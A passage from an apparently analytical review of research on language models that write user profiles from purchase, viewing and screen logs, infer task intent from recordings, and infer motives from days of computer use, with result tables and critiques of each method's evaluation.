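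When the added sentence asked for more films with dying dogs, the score rose by 0.048 with a language model as the judge and by 0.064 with embeddings. When it asked for fewer, the score fell by 0.027 with the language model but rose by 0.047 with embeddings, which produced more of the films the profile said to avoid. This is probably because the sentence mentions the topic either way, and the vectors reflect the topic more than the word "not". Profiles often omit dislikes, and an embedding may turn those they include into likes.

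### How BLUE rewards useful profiles

A language model given only a prompt will write a plausible profile, but that profile may not help anyone choose a product. BLUE trains the model with reinforcement learning, because many different profiles of a user could be valid and there is no known correct one to use as a training example. The model writes eight profiles of the same user, a program scores them by how well they predict the user's next purchase, and training makes the higher-scoring ones more likely.

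Most of the score comes from an embedding model that stays fixed during training. It makes one vector from the profile alone and another from the profile together with the user's ten latest purchases. For each vector *e*, with *h*⁺ as the vector of the item she bought next, the reward is

R(*e*) = log [ exp(sim(*e*, *h*⁺)/τ) / √(*Z*ᵤ × *Z*ᵢ) ]

Here sim is the similarity of two vectors, and τ, set to 0.07, controls how strongly differences in similarity count. *Z*ᵤ is the sum of the same exponential over the item she bought and 128 items she did not. *Z*ᵢ is the sum over her and the other users in the same training batch, each paired with the item she bought. The reward approaches its maximum of zero when her profile matches her next purchase much better than it matches other items, and much better than other users' profiles match that purchase.

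BLUE scores each profile by adding the rewards for the two vectors, plus one point if the language model, using only the profile, picks the right product in a multiple-choice question. It then compares each score with the average for the eight profiles. A penalty for differing too much from the original model keeps the text fluent. No person reads the profiles during training.

The team trained the profile writer on clothing purchases from Amazon and tested it on other kinds of goods and on Google's reviews of places in New York State. For each user, the system ranked the true next item among 99 random ones, so guessing would put it in the top ten one time in ten. The table shows how often each method put the true item in the top ten with the embedding model unchanged. The third column comes from a version that Tan and colleagues trained with a different reward, another language model's rating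 of how well the profile summarised the log.

| Test data | Full log, no profile | Untrained profile | Rewarded for a good summary | BLUE profile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clothing | 17.5% | 20.6% | 24.6% | 26.6% |
| Books | 25.6% | 39.8% | 41.2% | 46.6% |
| Electronics | 20.9% | 19.8% | 23.7% | 25.0% |
| Sports | 25.4% | 31.8% | 33.1% | 36.8% |
| Places in New York | 24.2% | 33.5% | 35.2% | 36.7% |

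BLUE did best on all five datasets, so rewarding usefulness helped. But the model rewarded for good summaries came close. Of the two rival methods that also rewarded prediction, it beat one on all five datasets and the other on three. Adding the ten latest purchases to BLUE's profile improved every result, for example from 46.6% to 51.6% for books.

These results show that skill at writing profiles transfers from clothes to books. They do not show that a profile written from clothing purchases helps recommend books, because the system wrote the book buyers' profiles from their book purchases. In a further test, the team also trained the embedding model on clothing. Conventional recommenders did better than BLUE on clothing, scoring up to 52.6% against its 40.6%. On books, BLUE scored 50.0% and the best conventional recommender scored 37.1%. Text seems to help most when a system has no training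 data from the domain where it makes recommendations.

Tan and colleagues also follow two users' profiles through training and conclude that the text becomes better grounded in the log. The first user had bought mostly cycling gear. The untrained model's profile included guesses about the next purchase, such as a reflective vest, a pump or a new bike, and training removed much of this. But the last version they print mentions an interest in "portable hydration solutions", although the log contains no bottles. The last profile of the New York user lists a church, a pizzeria and a branch of The Home Depot as examples of a taste for beaches and parks. A profile can evidently earn a good reward despite such errors, and Tan and colleagues acknowledge that the reward does not directly target faithfulness to the log.

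### Other things to reward

*Self-supervised User Profile Generation for Personalization* (Ju, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) introduces BUMP, a method meant to produce profiles that serve many tasks without collecting correct answers for each one. BUMP has a language model write a profile from 15 entries in a user's log, and hides the next entry. A second language model, the judge, uses the profile to find the hidden entry among eight from other users, and uses the hidden entry to find the profile among eight profiles of other users. Each search scores 1/log₂(*rank* + 1), where *rank* is the place the judge gives the correct item, so first place scores 1, second 0.63 and third 0.5.

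Each search corrects a weakness of the other. "Enjoys good films" fits almost any film fan's log, so it would score poorly when the judge has to tell that fan's profile from others. An odd detail might identify someone but not help predict what she will do next. Removing either search made the profiles less useful on nearly every measure. BUMP also penalises very long profiles, because a model can otherwise raise its score by adding general statements until any hidden entry seems plausible.

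Profiles from a version of BUMP with harder distractors helped a language model tag items by topic with 89.9% accuracy, compared with 71.3% for profiles from the profile-writing model before training. Profiles from a version trained on the correct tags gave 88.9%, those from the much larger Gemini 3 Pro gave 88.0%, and the unsummarised log gave 88.8%. The log beat every profile on tasks that asked for text in the user's style, because a summary of someone's interests leaves out their wording.

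BUMP needs no labels, but it still learns from what the user did next. In *Hierarchical Multi-Persona Induction from User Behavioral Logs*, Choi, Jeong and colleagues (2026) train their system on neither labels nor the user's next actions. They argue that good predictions are only limited evidence that a profile describes the log accurately. Their system also writes several personas for each user, since one log can mix unrelated interests.

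A language model condenses each day's searches and clicks into short notes about what the user was trying to do. A second model then sorts the notes into groups and writes a persona for each group, listing the notes that support it. On data from a large Korean online service, an average of 291 log entries became about 84 notes and then about five personas.

The reward is higher if the notes in a group resemble one another and differ from the rest. It also depends on a language model's judgement of whether the notes fit the persona's title and support each of the persona's statements. The reward is lower if groups are very small or very large, or if too many notes are left out, but no part of it measures prediction of future clicks.

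Training often made the model's claims more modest. Before training, the model described one user as a "Practical homemaker and household manager", and afterwards as a "Household shopper with frequent Costco use". GPT-5.1 judged the personas for truthfulness, meaning whether the log supports their statements, on a scale from 0 to 1. The trained model's personas scored 0.89, compared with 0.77 for those written by Claude 4.5. A persona could score perfectly and still be wrong about the user if someone else in the household did the shopping.

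These personas also predicted behaviour better. Choi and colleagues used each persona to rank tens of thousands of items and checked whether the top 100 included anything the user opened in the following week. This was true for 50% of personas before training and 74% after, even though the training did not reward predicting clicks.

### A live test on a video platform

The experiments described so far used stored data. Wang and colleagues tested written personas on live traffic. Running a large language model for every user would be too slow and expensive, so they had Gemini 1.5 Pro write personas for tens of thousands of users and trained the much smaller Gemini Nano to imitate those personas. The training raised the share of cases in which Nano followed the instructions from less than 0.1% to 99%.

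When someone opens the site, the system looks in its database for an up-to-date persona. If there is none, it starts a background job to write one but loads the page without waiting, so the new persona takes effect on a later visit. A filter checks the new persona for unsafe or sensitive interests, and if it finds any, the system keeps the previous persona.

Given a two-part prompt, the model first names the interest behind each group of videos, then proposes three "creative and exploratory" interests related to each one but new to the user. For someone who watches cooking videos, it might propose the history of the spice trade. The log doesn't state this interest, so the model is guessing from its knowledge of which subjects go together. The user's response to the recommendation tests the guess.

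For each request, the system picks one interest from the log and one new interest at random. The platform's existing recommender then searches for suitable videos only among those related to the chosen interests. Another program ranks the results together with videos from other sources, so the user may not see a video found through a persona.

The A/B test compared the existing system with and without personas on two equal groups of users for more than 30 days. Personas raised watch time by 0.04%, about a second and a half per hour, and the number of active users by 0.03%. Both differences were statistically significant, and such small percentages add up to large totals on a platform of this size. Most of the gain in watch time that users found satisfying came from less active users, perhaps because the model can infer more from a short log.

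The number of topics that people engaged with also rose by 0.04%. Videos from the new interests appeared 41% less often than videos from the old ones, but people were 13.6% more likely to watch them when they did appear. Wang and colleagues take this as a sign that the model finds interests an ordinary recommender misses. The higher watch rate may also be a selection effect, if the ranking program has a higher threshold for unfamiliar subjects and so shows only the most promising of those videos. Choosing interests at random could also explain part of the overall gain, since it adds variety and was not done for the other group.

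The team surveyed thousands of users in the United States to check whether the personas were accurate, which an A/B test of watch time can't show. Each user saw three videos from their own history and a label the model had written for the group. Over 80% of those who remembered the videos said the label summarised them very or extremely closely, and 71% expressed a strong interest in more videos on the subject. A full profile covers much more than a label for three videos, and researchers at the music service Deezer have asked listeners to judge full profiles. The complaints included missing interests, outdated ones and interests inferred from occasional viewing.

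### Is it still a model of clicks?

Kleinberg et al. imagine a pantry that predicts its owner's eating very accurately but is wrong about what he wants. A similar objection applies to profiles that are rewarded for predicting clicks or purchases. They are still models of that behaviour, even though they are worded in terms of what the user "likes" and "prefers".

If one profile says that a woman loves her late-night cooking videos and another says that she watches them against her better judgement, both earn the same reward as long as they predict the same clicks. When an embedding model does the scoring, one might score slightly higher because its wording is closer to the title of the next video, not because it is true. Training on this reward therefore does nothing to correct a wrong explanation that the language model tends to give. A profile made of numbers has the same limitation, but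 nobody would read it as an explanation of why she watches.

An experiment by Choi and colleagues suggests that unsupported statements in a profile hardly harm predictions, so rewarding prediction alone does little to keep a model truthful. When they removed the reward for truthfulness, the truthfulness score fell from 0.89 to 0.84, but the success rate in predicting the next week's behaviour fell only from 73.7% to 72.6%.

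One reply is that engineers could instead reward a profile for predicting how satisfied people say they are, or for working in a task unlike the one that produced the log. A new task could distinguish between explanations that predict the same clicks, much as observing an agent in a second environment helps to infer its goals.

BLUE offers some evidence on stated satisfaction, because its tests included predicting the star rating a user gave to their next purchase. The table shows the average error, in stars, for the Amazon data, so lower is better.

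| Test data | Untrained profile | BLUE profile | Ten latest purchases | Ten purchases and BLUE profile | Full log |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clothing | 1.70 | 1.60 | 1.26 | 1.02 | 1.05 |
| Books | 1.64 | 1.54 | 1.03 | 0.87 | 0.86 |
| Electronics | 1.79 | 1.66 | 1.24 | 1.09 | 1.10 |
| Sports | 1.50 | 1.49 | 1.21 | 0.88 | 1.04 |

The trained profile predicted ratings poorly on its own, only slightly better than the untrained one. Combined with ten actual purchases and their ratings, it predicted ratings about as well as the full log or better. The profile therefore contained some information about satisfaction, even though its training had rewarded only predictions of what people bought. The ratings may have added information the profile lacked, such as whether the customer usually gives three stars or five.

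This only partly supports the reply. People rate things they have already chosen to buy, so their ratings are weak evidence about cases where someone keeps choosing what they would rather avoid. The pantry's owner, for example, might still give his Doritos five stars. Training profiles to predict ratings also made little difference in Ju and colleagues' experiments. Those profiles had an average error of 0.218 stars, compared with 0.236 for untrained profiles and 0.214 for the best version of BUMP. Wang and colleagues did ask people directly about their interests, but used the answers to evaluate the personas, not to train them.

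In *Text as a Universal Interface for Transferable Personalization*, Liu, Guan and colleagues (2026) tested whether a profile still works when the task changes. They trained a model to write profiles, using data on book purchases, news clicks and choices between chatbot answers. Its reward was the probability that a second model gave to the user's real choice after reading the profile. The profiles worked about equally well when other language models read them, which supports the claim that text is portable.

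Moving a profile to a new activity was harder. When the trained model wrote a profile from choices between chatbot answers and used it to predict which of two news articles a user would prefer, it was right 74.9% of the time, compared with 57.9% for the untrained model and 50% for guessing. In the other direction, from news clicks to chatbot answers, the trained model scored 51.1% and the untrained one 50.4%. Liu and colleagues suggest this is because feedback in conversation reveals more about a person than clicks on news do. They built these tests by combining existing datasets, so they did not follow real people from one service to another.

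## Can a language model name the task behind a sequence of actions?

Researchers mostly judge written user profiles by what they predict, because no shop or video service has a correct profile of each user to compare them with. A guess about a task is easier to check if someone wrote the task down before carrying it out. Berkovitch and colleagues used two datasets with such written instructions, made for training software agents (programs that operate websites and phones for a user), to measure how often people and language models can recover an instruction from the actions that followed it.

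### Testing people and models

The web recordings came from Mind2Web, where workers proposed tasks on popular websites and then recorded themselves doing them. One task was to find experiences in London that last at most an hour and have at least four stars. The phone recordings came from Android in the Zoo, a filtered subset of a larger dataset.

A model received a screenshot for every step, with a red box around the item the user clicked or a mark where the user tapped. It described the steps one by one and then stated the whole task in a sentence.

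Two people rarely word a task identically, so the researchers needed a rule for when two descriptions mean the same thing. Within a given website or app, description A satisfies description B if every reasonable way of fulfilling A also fulfils B. "Purchase the earliest train ticket to Edinburgh" satisfies "Purchase a train ticket to Edinburgh", because buying the earliest ticket fulfils both. The reverse is false, because a ticket for a later train would fulfil only the second description. Two descriptions match if each satisfies the other, and match partially if only one satisfies the other.

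The meaning of words depends on the website or app. For example, "a large dining table" matches "a dining table for 10–12 people" on a site that classifies tables of that size as large.

Two language-processing specialists who did not know the datasets each described 50 recordings of each kind. The researchers compared these descriptions with the original instructions, and did the same for 100 descriptions from each model on each dataset.

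| Describer | Web: match | Web: partial | Web: no match | Phone: match | Phone: partial | Phone: no match |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 80% | 13% | 7% | 76% | 22% | 2% |
| GPT-4 | 44% | 42% | 14% | 59% | 19% | 22% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 58% | 22% | 20% | 57% | 26% | 17% |

Both models date from spring 2024. GPT-4's descriptions tended to be too general, and 12% of its web descriptions began with "Navigate". Gemini more often got the gist but gave wrong or excessive details. Both sometimes included information that the user could not have had at the start. For example, if someone set out to read recent news about Apple stock, a model might name the particular article she opened. The models that Gu and colleagues tested on stories made a similar mistake when they predicted behaviour from facts that the characters didn't know.

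For *GUIDE*, Yang, Yu and colleagues (2026) recorded 54 novices thinking aloud as they worked on open-ended tasks in programs such as Photoshop and Excel. They tested newer models by showing them 32 frames from a segment of a recording, without the sound, and asking them to choose the user's immediate goal from four options. Gemini 2.5 Pro had drafted the options using the narration, and the researchers had checked them.

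Claude Sonnet 4.5 chose the true goal 71.4% of the time and Gemini 2.5 Pro 67.8%, compared with 25% for guessing. The scores fell to 65.4% and 64.3% on a stricter measure, which required a model to prefer the true goal to each of the three wrong ones in separate comparisons. These figures are not comparable with the match rates, because choosing a goal from a list is easier than writing one, but a novice's experiments in Photoshop are harder to follow than a set task on a website. Claude Sonnet 4.5 came out in September 2025, so today's models would probably do better.

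### What no reader can recover

Some of the instructions that people missed were impossible to recover. One was "Turn WiFi on" for a phone whose WiFi was already on. The recording shows someone opening the WiFi settings and stopping there, so the readers described the task as showing the settings. A person who only wanted to look at the settings would have done the same, so even a better model could not tell from the recording which goal the person had.

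The sushi booking, by contrast, slightly favours the narrow goal, that the user wanted this particular restaurant rather than any nearby. A user who would have been equally happy with any of ten restaurants would pick this one about one time in ten, whereas a user who wanted this one would always pick it. To weigh the two goals, however, a reader must also know how often people set out with a particular restaurant in mind, which a single recording can't show. Berkovitch and colleagues expect a model to give the most likely goal, as reflected in the dataset, so the right answer depends partly on what kinds of task the dataset's creators wrote.

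General knowledge can also mislead readers. One worker's task was to book a truck with 12-inch wheels. Only one truck on the site had them, and it was also the cheapest. Both readers incorrectly said that the user wanted the cheapest truck, which is a common preference.

Agreement between readers is weak evidence that they are right. On the phone tasks, the two readers' descriptions matched each other 94% of the time but matched the original instruction only 76% of the time. On the web tasks, the two rates were nearly equal, at 81% and 80%. The instruction and both descriptions all matched for 72% of the web recordings, so Berkovitch and colleagues conclude that most of these recordings are probably unambiguous.

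### Summarising each step first

The models in these tests run in data centres, so a service that used them would have to send its users' screenshots there. A model small enough to run on a phone could keep the screenshots private, but small models struggle with a long series of screens. When asked to reason through a whole recording, they tend to write poor notes that cover only part of it. *Small Models, Big Results* (Cohen, Halpern and colleagues, 2025) therefore splits the job into two stages.

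In the first stage, the model summarises one step at a time. It also receives the steps immediately before and after, because the next screen often shows what a click did. Each summary has one field for relevant screen details and another for what the user did.

The models kept adding guesses about the user's purpose. When asked to be concise, they left out important details, and when asked for everything, including intent, they speculated too much. The researchers therefore gave them a third field, "speculative intent", for these guesses and deleted its contents before the second stage.

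In the second stage, a model reads all the summaries and writes the overall intent. Cohen and colleagues trained it with the original instructions as the correct answers, after removing any details that were missing from the summaries. Otherwise the model would have learned to invent details.

They scored the results by breaking each description into separate facts. Precision, *P*, is the share of the model's facts that are in the true intent, and recall, *R*, is the share of the true intent's facts that the model included. The combined score is F1 = 2*PR*/(*P* + *R*). Suppose the instruction is to book a flight to Los Angeles on Friday, and the model writes that the user wanted to book a flight to Los Angeles for two people. The instruction and the model's description each contain three facts and share two, so precision, recall and F1 are all 0.67.

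| Model and method | Websites | Phones |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Flash 8B, step-by-step prompt | 0.659 | 0.594 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash 8B, trained on whole recordings | 0.653 | 0.611 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash 8B, two stages | 0.752 | 0.630 |
| Qwen2 VL 7B, step-by-step prompt | 0.563 | 0.538 |
| Qwen2 VL 7B, trained on whole recordings | 0.610 | 0.506 |
| Qwen2 VL 7B, two stages | 0.623 | 0.608 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro, step-by-step prompt | 0.730 | 0.634 |

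The two-stage method gave both small models their best scores. On websites, it helped Gemini Flash score slightly higher than the much larger Gemini 1.5 Pro, which had no special training. The lead is small given that repeated scoring of the same output varied with a standard deviation of 0.016. Most of the improvement came from splitting the work into two stages. Without any training, the two-stage version of Gemini Flash still scored 0.724 on websites.

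The full method scored 0.752. Its score fell to 0.711 when the neighbouring steps were hidden, and to 0.731 when the model wrote free-form summaries that kept its guesses. Discarding early guesses therefore helped, but less than showing the model the neighbouring steps.

The summaries lost 16% of the true facts, and the second stage lost 18% of those that remained. The method costs two to three times as much as running the small model once, but Gemini 1.5 Pro costs more than 30 times as much as the small model per word processed.

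The phone scores are lower partly because some instructions left no trace in the recordings. One was to delete all emails from a sender who had not sent any. For 100 phone recordings, Cohen and colleagues had experts write new descriptions from the recordings alone. The two-stage score rose from 0.596 against the original instructions to 0.701 against the experts' descriptions, and Gemini 1.5 Pro's rose from 0.635 to 0.724. Cohen and colleagues attribute the difference to noise in the original data. But the experts saw the same evidence as the models, so the higher scores measure how well a model agrees with a careful reader, who would still miss a goal that left no trace, such as deleting those emails.

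### Does a person's history help?

A user's earlier bookings might show whether she wanted sushi or just dinner if one recording cannot. *IntPro* (Liu, Wu et al., 2026) tested this idea on three kinds of short record: passages readers had highlighted in articles, lines of scripted dialogue, and posts on the Chinese social network Weibo. Each record had a label for its intent, such as wanting a definition of a highlighted term.

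IntPro stores each person's past records with their labels. A language model has explained, for each record, what the person did, what they wanted and which clue showed it. Given a new record, IntPro can answer immediately or search these records first. To search, it writes one or more possible explanations of the new record and retrieves the two or four past records whose explanations are most similar. It searches by explanation because two posts about the same subject may have different purposes.

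Liu and colleagues trained the model to decide when to retrieve from the library. During training, it makes eight attempts at each record, and α is the fraction it gets right. A correct answer earns a bonus of α without retrieval and 1 − α with it. A wrong answer loses 1 − α without retrieval and α with it. The model therefore gains more from retrieval on records it usually gets wrong.

The table shows the share of intents that each system identified correctly. The IntPro rows all use the same trained model, Qwen3-4B, which is small enough to run on a laptop.

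| System | Highlights | Dialogue | Weibo posts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash, no history | 32.4% | 41.4% | 46.3% |
| Gemini 3 Flash, with history | 40.2% | 46.1% | 67.7% |
| IntPro, never retrieving | 48.7% | 67.3% | 75.5% |
| IntPro, always retrieving | 45.4% | 66.9% | 77.2% |
| IntPro, choosing when to retrieve | 51.5% | 69.7% | 79.6% |

History improved the trained model's results by two to four percentage points when the model could choose whether to retrieve it. The model retrieved history for 12% of highlights, 20% of dialogue lines and 45% of posts. Retrieving it every time made the results worse on two of the three datasets.

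Personal knowledge may explain only part of Gemini's 21-point gain on Weibo. The retrieved records came with the correct labels, so Gemini could also learn from them how the annotators used the seven intent categories. Another version of Qwen3-4B, trained on labelled posts without any personal history, scored 77.2%. Gemini's score rose only from 41.6 to 44.5 on a measure that gives all seven intents equal weight, so most of its gain came from the common intents. Retrieving other people's labelled posts instead of the user's own would help to separate the effect of personal knowledge from that of seeing labelled examples.

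A person's history can supply a prior that fits them better than general knowledge does, but that prior can be wrong in a particular case. When a character said "You are really good", which could have been sarcastic, four earlier records of praise led IntPro to the correct reading. But when a character whose past lines were full of denials advised someone to "Just do nothing", the history led IntPro to mistake the advice for opposition.

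These records are much simpler than screen recordings, and few real histories come with labelled intents. *PersonalAlign* (Lyu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) used two months of phone records from 91 people. Its system used the records to fill in details that a vague instruction left out and to suggest routine actions before the user asked. It improved performance by 15.7% on the first task and 7.3% on the second.

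However, the researchers chose test cases in which the history contained a clear pattern. For most users, most actions were one-offs, and some users had no identifiable routine. A person's history does little to help interpret something she has never done before.

### Browsing, changes of mind and failure

Reversed datasets leave out much of what people do with computers. Berkovitch and colleagues assumed that every recording showed a completed task, and their judges rejected recordings that did not fulfil the instruction. Together with other faulty examples, these made up 17% of the phone sample and about 5% of the web sample. The researchers acknowledge that real users switch between tasks, start with vague goals that later change, and make more mistakes.

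Yang, Sheng and colleagues (2025) make the same criticism in *FC-MIR* and add recordings of everyday phone use. Four experts rated a model's summaries of 30 recordings, some of everyday use and some made by a software agent, and gave the inferred intents 90% of the possible marks for being reasonable. Being reasonable is an easier standard to meet than a match, and "book the cheapest truck" might well have passed.

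Another approach is to ask people what they are doing while they do it. *Act2Intention* (Yan, Ding and colleagues, 2026) used two months of phone logs from 90 people, who typed a short statement of their intention when they switched apps. A model received the actions for five intentions in a row and had to find where each began and ended before describing it. GPT-4o placed the boundaries correctly for 20% of the intentions and Gemini 1.5 Pro for 69%. Four small models trained on the data did so for 97–100%, perhaps because people stated their intentions at app switches, which gave the models a simple rule to learn.

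Describing the intentions remained difficult. Yan and colleagues turned the model's description and the user's own statement into vectors and measured their similarity, where 1 means the vectors point in the same direction. GPT-4o scored 0.25, Gemini 1.5 Pro 0.32 and the best trained model 0.50. No value of this measure corresponds to a match, so the scores are hard to compare with those from the reversed datasets. The trained models also had an advantage because they were tested on later logs from people whose earlier logs were in their training data.

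Sometimes a user has no goal worth acting on, and a model should recognize this. *PIRA-Bench* (Chai, Tang et al., 2026) tests this ability with 100 recordings, some of which mix several tasks with idle browsing while others contain only aimless activity. A model has to propose what the user will want to do next, or propose nothing. Its final score is its average F1 on recordings with a goal, multiplied by 1/(1 + ln(1 + *n*)), where *n* is the average number of goals it invents for each recording without one. A model that invents one goal per aimless recording loses 41% of its score.

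The correct answers are the goals that at least two of three annotators inferred, so a guess they share, such as that the user wants the cheapest truck, would count as correct. The annotators also worked from invented user profiles. For the same housing search, the expected answer is that a wealthy user wants to buy an expensive home, while a student wants to rent a cheap one. That answer would be wrong for a wealthy user looking for a flat for her student son.

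The think-aloud recordings in GUIDE include users' changes of mind and failures as they happened. Yang and colleagues sorted the users' behaviour into nine states, such as exploring options, acting confidently and being frustrated. No model identified the state correctly more than 44.6% of the time. The most common error was mistaking frustration or troubleshooting for purposeful action or exploration. Repeatedly pressing "undo" can signal confusion or careful refinement, and the models tended to interpret users' actions as progress.

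The models also overlooked most requests for help that users made only aloud or through a search engine. The researchers had cut these requests from the video. Claude Sonnet 4.5, the best model at choosing goals, recognised only 9% of the moments when users needed help. When the researchers told it which state the user was in, it recognised 37%.

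## Can a language model find the motives behind days of computer use?

A recording of one task may show what someone was booking, but a motive outlasts any single task and can influence many, so inferring it takes a longer trace that covers more than one program. The General User Models of Shaikh and colleagues work from such traces, for example inferring from a wedding invitation that a user might need a suit. In *Behavior Latticing*, Zhao, Yang and colleagues (2026) argue that such systems mostly describe what people do, and propose a method for inferring why.

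### From screenshots to statements about a person

A General User Model starts with observations, which are records of what appeared on the screen and what the user did. A program takes screenshots as the user types and clicks. A model that can process images then transcribes the text and describes the user's actions across up to ten screenshots. Emails, notifications and files can also be observations. When the first author added his step counts and exercise logs, the system inferred, with a confidence of 0.6, that he was putting a paper deadline ahead of exercise.

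An audit module decides whether to pass on each observation. It first looks up what the system has already inferred about how the user shares information. A language model then answers questions about the new observation, such as what kind of data it contains and who would receive it. If a professor who discusses money only with his spouse types in a bank password, the audit should block that screen but let through a work email about a conference.

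Next, the propose module turns observations into propositions, which are statements about the user in ordinary language. The language model writes its reasoning first. In one example, the screenshots show the user switching between a draft paper and a video of an ice cream recipe. The model writes that he appears distracted, then gives the proposition that he periodically views ice cream recipes while writing. It also gives the proposition a confidence score and a decay score. The decay score is included because "is eating ice cream" goes out of date sooner than "is a PhD student".

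The retrieve module searches for earlier propositions related to the new one. It scores them by the words they share with it and multiplies each score by exp(−2α × *age*), where *age* is in days and α is the decay score. A proposition loses 86% of its score in one day if α is 1, and in ten days if α is 0.1. The module also avoids picking propositions that repeat one another. A language model then sorts the results into identical, similar and unrelated.

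The revise module then rewrites old propositions to account for new ones. Suppose the user sends an ice cream recipe to a colleague during a meeting, and the old and new propositions each have a confidence of 6 out of 10. The model merges them into "User is regularly distracted by ice cream recipes", with a confidence of 10. Contradictory evidence can lower a score. A proposition whose score falls to zero stays on record but no longer appears in ordinary searches.

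In this example, the system became more confident in an interpretation because of evidence that barely bears on it. The second event is good evidence that the user keeps looking at ice cream recipes, but weaker evidence that they distract him, because someone taking deliberate breaks from writing might look at them just as often. The user was the paper's first author, who confirms that recipes are his favourite distraction, but the system didn't have that confirmation when it raised the score.

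### A guess about a suit

The confidence score is the model's rating of how much evidence supports a proposition. The prompt includes an instruction to be conservative, since the user may only have glanced at a window. The score is not a posterior in the sense of Bayes' rule, because the model does not have to list rival explanations and the scores do not have to add up to 1. Lumière's bar chart showed what else an Excel user might be trying to do, but a confidence of 0.4 that a wedding guest needs to buy or rent a suit does not show how likely it is that he owns one, can borrow one or will not attend.

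Shaikh and colleagues built an assistant, Gumbo, that acts on such guesses. For the wedding, it could combine the propositions that the user would probably travel to Chicago (0.8), owned no suitable formal clothes (0.6) and had to watch his budget (0.5). It found him an affordable place to rent a suit.

Gumbo does not show every suggestion it generates. The language model first estimates the probability *P* that the user would find a suggestion useful and the benefit *B* if he did. It also estimates the cost *C*₁ of an unwanted interruption and the cost *C*₂ of failing to offer help he needed. Gumbo interrupts if

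*P* × *B* − (1 − *P*) × *C*₁ > −*P* × *C*₂

If *B* were 6, *C*₁ were 4 and *C*₂ were 2, Gumbo would interrupt whenever *P* was above one third. Acting on a guess that is probably wrong can therefore be worthwhile if a mistake does little harm. For example, a guest who already owns a suit loses only a few seconds by glancing at a list of rental shops.

### Testing the statements on email and screens

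In the first test, 18 people exported the last 200 emails from their main inboxes and ran the system on them. Each then judged 30 propositions as accurate or inaccurate. Ten came from the full system, ten from a version that could revise recent propositions but not search for older ones, and ten from a version that worked from the current email alone. Participants also ranked the three versions.

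| Version | Judged accurate | Brier score | Comparisons won |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full system | 76% | 0.17 | 62% |
| No retrieval | 73% | 0.36 | 46% |
| No retrieval or revision | 74% | no confidence scores | 42% |

The differences in accuracy were not significant, although participants preferred the full system's propositions. Shaikh and colleagues point out that accuracy alone is too easy a goal, since a system could be accurate by stating only that the user is using a computer.

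The Brier score measures how well the confidence scores matched the judgements. It is the average of (*p* − *y*)², where *p* is the stated confidence and *y* is 1 for an accurate proposition and 0 for an inaccurate one, so lower is better. Shaikh and colleagues conclude from the full system's score of 0.17 that it is well calibrated, but giving every proposition a confidence of 76% would have scored almost as well, at about 0.18. Giving every proposition 50% would have scored 0.25, which is still better than the version without retrieval.

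Still, the confidence scores carried some information, because participants judged all the propositions with the highest confidence to be accurate. Most of the calibration error came from accurate propositions with low scores. This is safer than overconfidence, because it leads an assistant to hold back rather than act on something false.

The perfect result among the highest-scoring inferences is weak evidence that the system can find motives, because plain facts, such as a person's employer, tended to get high scores, while uncomfortably personal inferences often got lower ones. The system inferred from one participant's emails about food deliveries that they valued convenience and were willing to pay for it.

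Some errors came from treating the inbox as representative of a participant's life. The system gave too much weight to a single hobby or a recent purchase, and one participant complained that it had, with fairly high confidence, mistaken a phishing email for a real interest. Participants also flagged 7 of the full system's 180 propositions as privacy breaches that the audit should have stopped. One of these participants was surprised to see friends mentioned by name.

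In the second test, five people ran Gumbo on their own computers for five days. On the first day it only observed their activity. The participants judged 79% of its propositions accurate, but the Brier score was 0.28, worse than the 0.25 from assigning every proposition a 50% probability. Shaikh and colleagues again attribute the error to underconfidence.

Some of these propositions were closer to motives and feelings, such as that one person was unhappy at work and that another prioritized communicating with an advisor over other people. The participants labelled both correct. They could easily name the websites or messages behind factual propositions but found it harder to explain where the ones about motives and feelings came from.

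Participants rated a quarter of Gumbo's suggestions strong or excellent. One participant received a moving plan that accounted for a roommate, a budget and worries about the move. Another 21% of suggestions were on the right track but failed when Gumbo tried to carry them out. These results show that the system can learn useful details about someone's life. They are weaker evidence that it can find motives, since a good moving plan depends more on the date and budget than on the reason for the move.

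### Grouping behaviour that looks unrelated

General User Models look for propositions that resemble one another. Zhao and colleagues argue that this method misses many motives, because actions with a common motive may have nothing else in common. One of their participants checked his Instagram likes, his ranking in programming contests and his peers' salaries. Their system connected the three and inferred that he judged himself by external measures. He had been aware of each habit but would not have connected them himself. A search for propositions similar to "checks Instagram likes" would probably not have returned the one about salaries.

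Zhao and colleagues' method, behaviour latticing, starts with a layer of observations from the screen, which they describe as factual. However, they generate these observations by prompting the model to bridge the gap between what users do and what they think or feel, so the observations already include some interpretation.

A second model then receives all the observations from one day. It groups those that form a recurring pattern or seem to conflict, and for each group it writes an "insight", an inference about the user's motivation. An observation can belong to several groups or to none. Next, the model groups these daily insights across days. Each final insight includes the contexts where it applies and links to the supporting evidence.

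Overlapping groups matter because the meaning of an observation can depend on which others it is grouped with. Suppose a user is juggling administrative tasks. Grouped with an offer to do extra work for her lab, this suggests that she tends to overcommit. Grouped with several unfinished high-priority tasks, it suggests "productive procrastination", in which she keeps busy with small jobs to avoid a large one. The lattice can keep both explanations, whereas a method that put each observation in only one group could keep only one of them.

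Bayes' rule requires weighing both explanations as well as keeping them, and each has to account for all the evidence, including the parts that fit it badly. The same person may well volunteer for lab service and leave important work unfinished. If the model collects the observations that suit overcommitment in one group and those that suit procrastination in another, both explanations will look well supported, and the method doesn't calculate which is more probable.

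The instructions also push the model towards interpretation. They require at least three insights from each set of observations and recommend looking for tensions and contradictions. They include no option to report that a day was unremarkable. In the second round, the model must keep any insight it cannot merge with others, so an insight from a single day can reach the final list.

### How much accuracy does depth cost?

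Zhao and colleagues compared latticing with General User Models on nine people who had recorded their screens for at least four days. Each person rated equal numbers of statements from the two systems, for a total of 174 ratings on a scale from −3 to 3. The ratings showed how strongly people agreed that a statement was accurate (accuracy) and that it revealed something important about who they were, beyond what they did (depth).

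| Average rating | General User Model | Behaviour latticing |
|---|---|---|
| Depth | −0.37 | 1.17 |
| Accuracy | 1.72 | 1.30 |

The gain in depth is large and very unlikely to be due to chance (p < 0.001). Part of it could come from the instructions, because one system is prompted for motives and the other for statements with clear evidence. The comparison does not measure how much the layers contributed.

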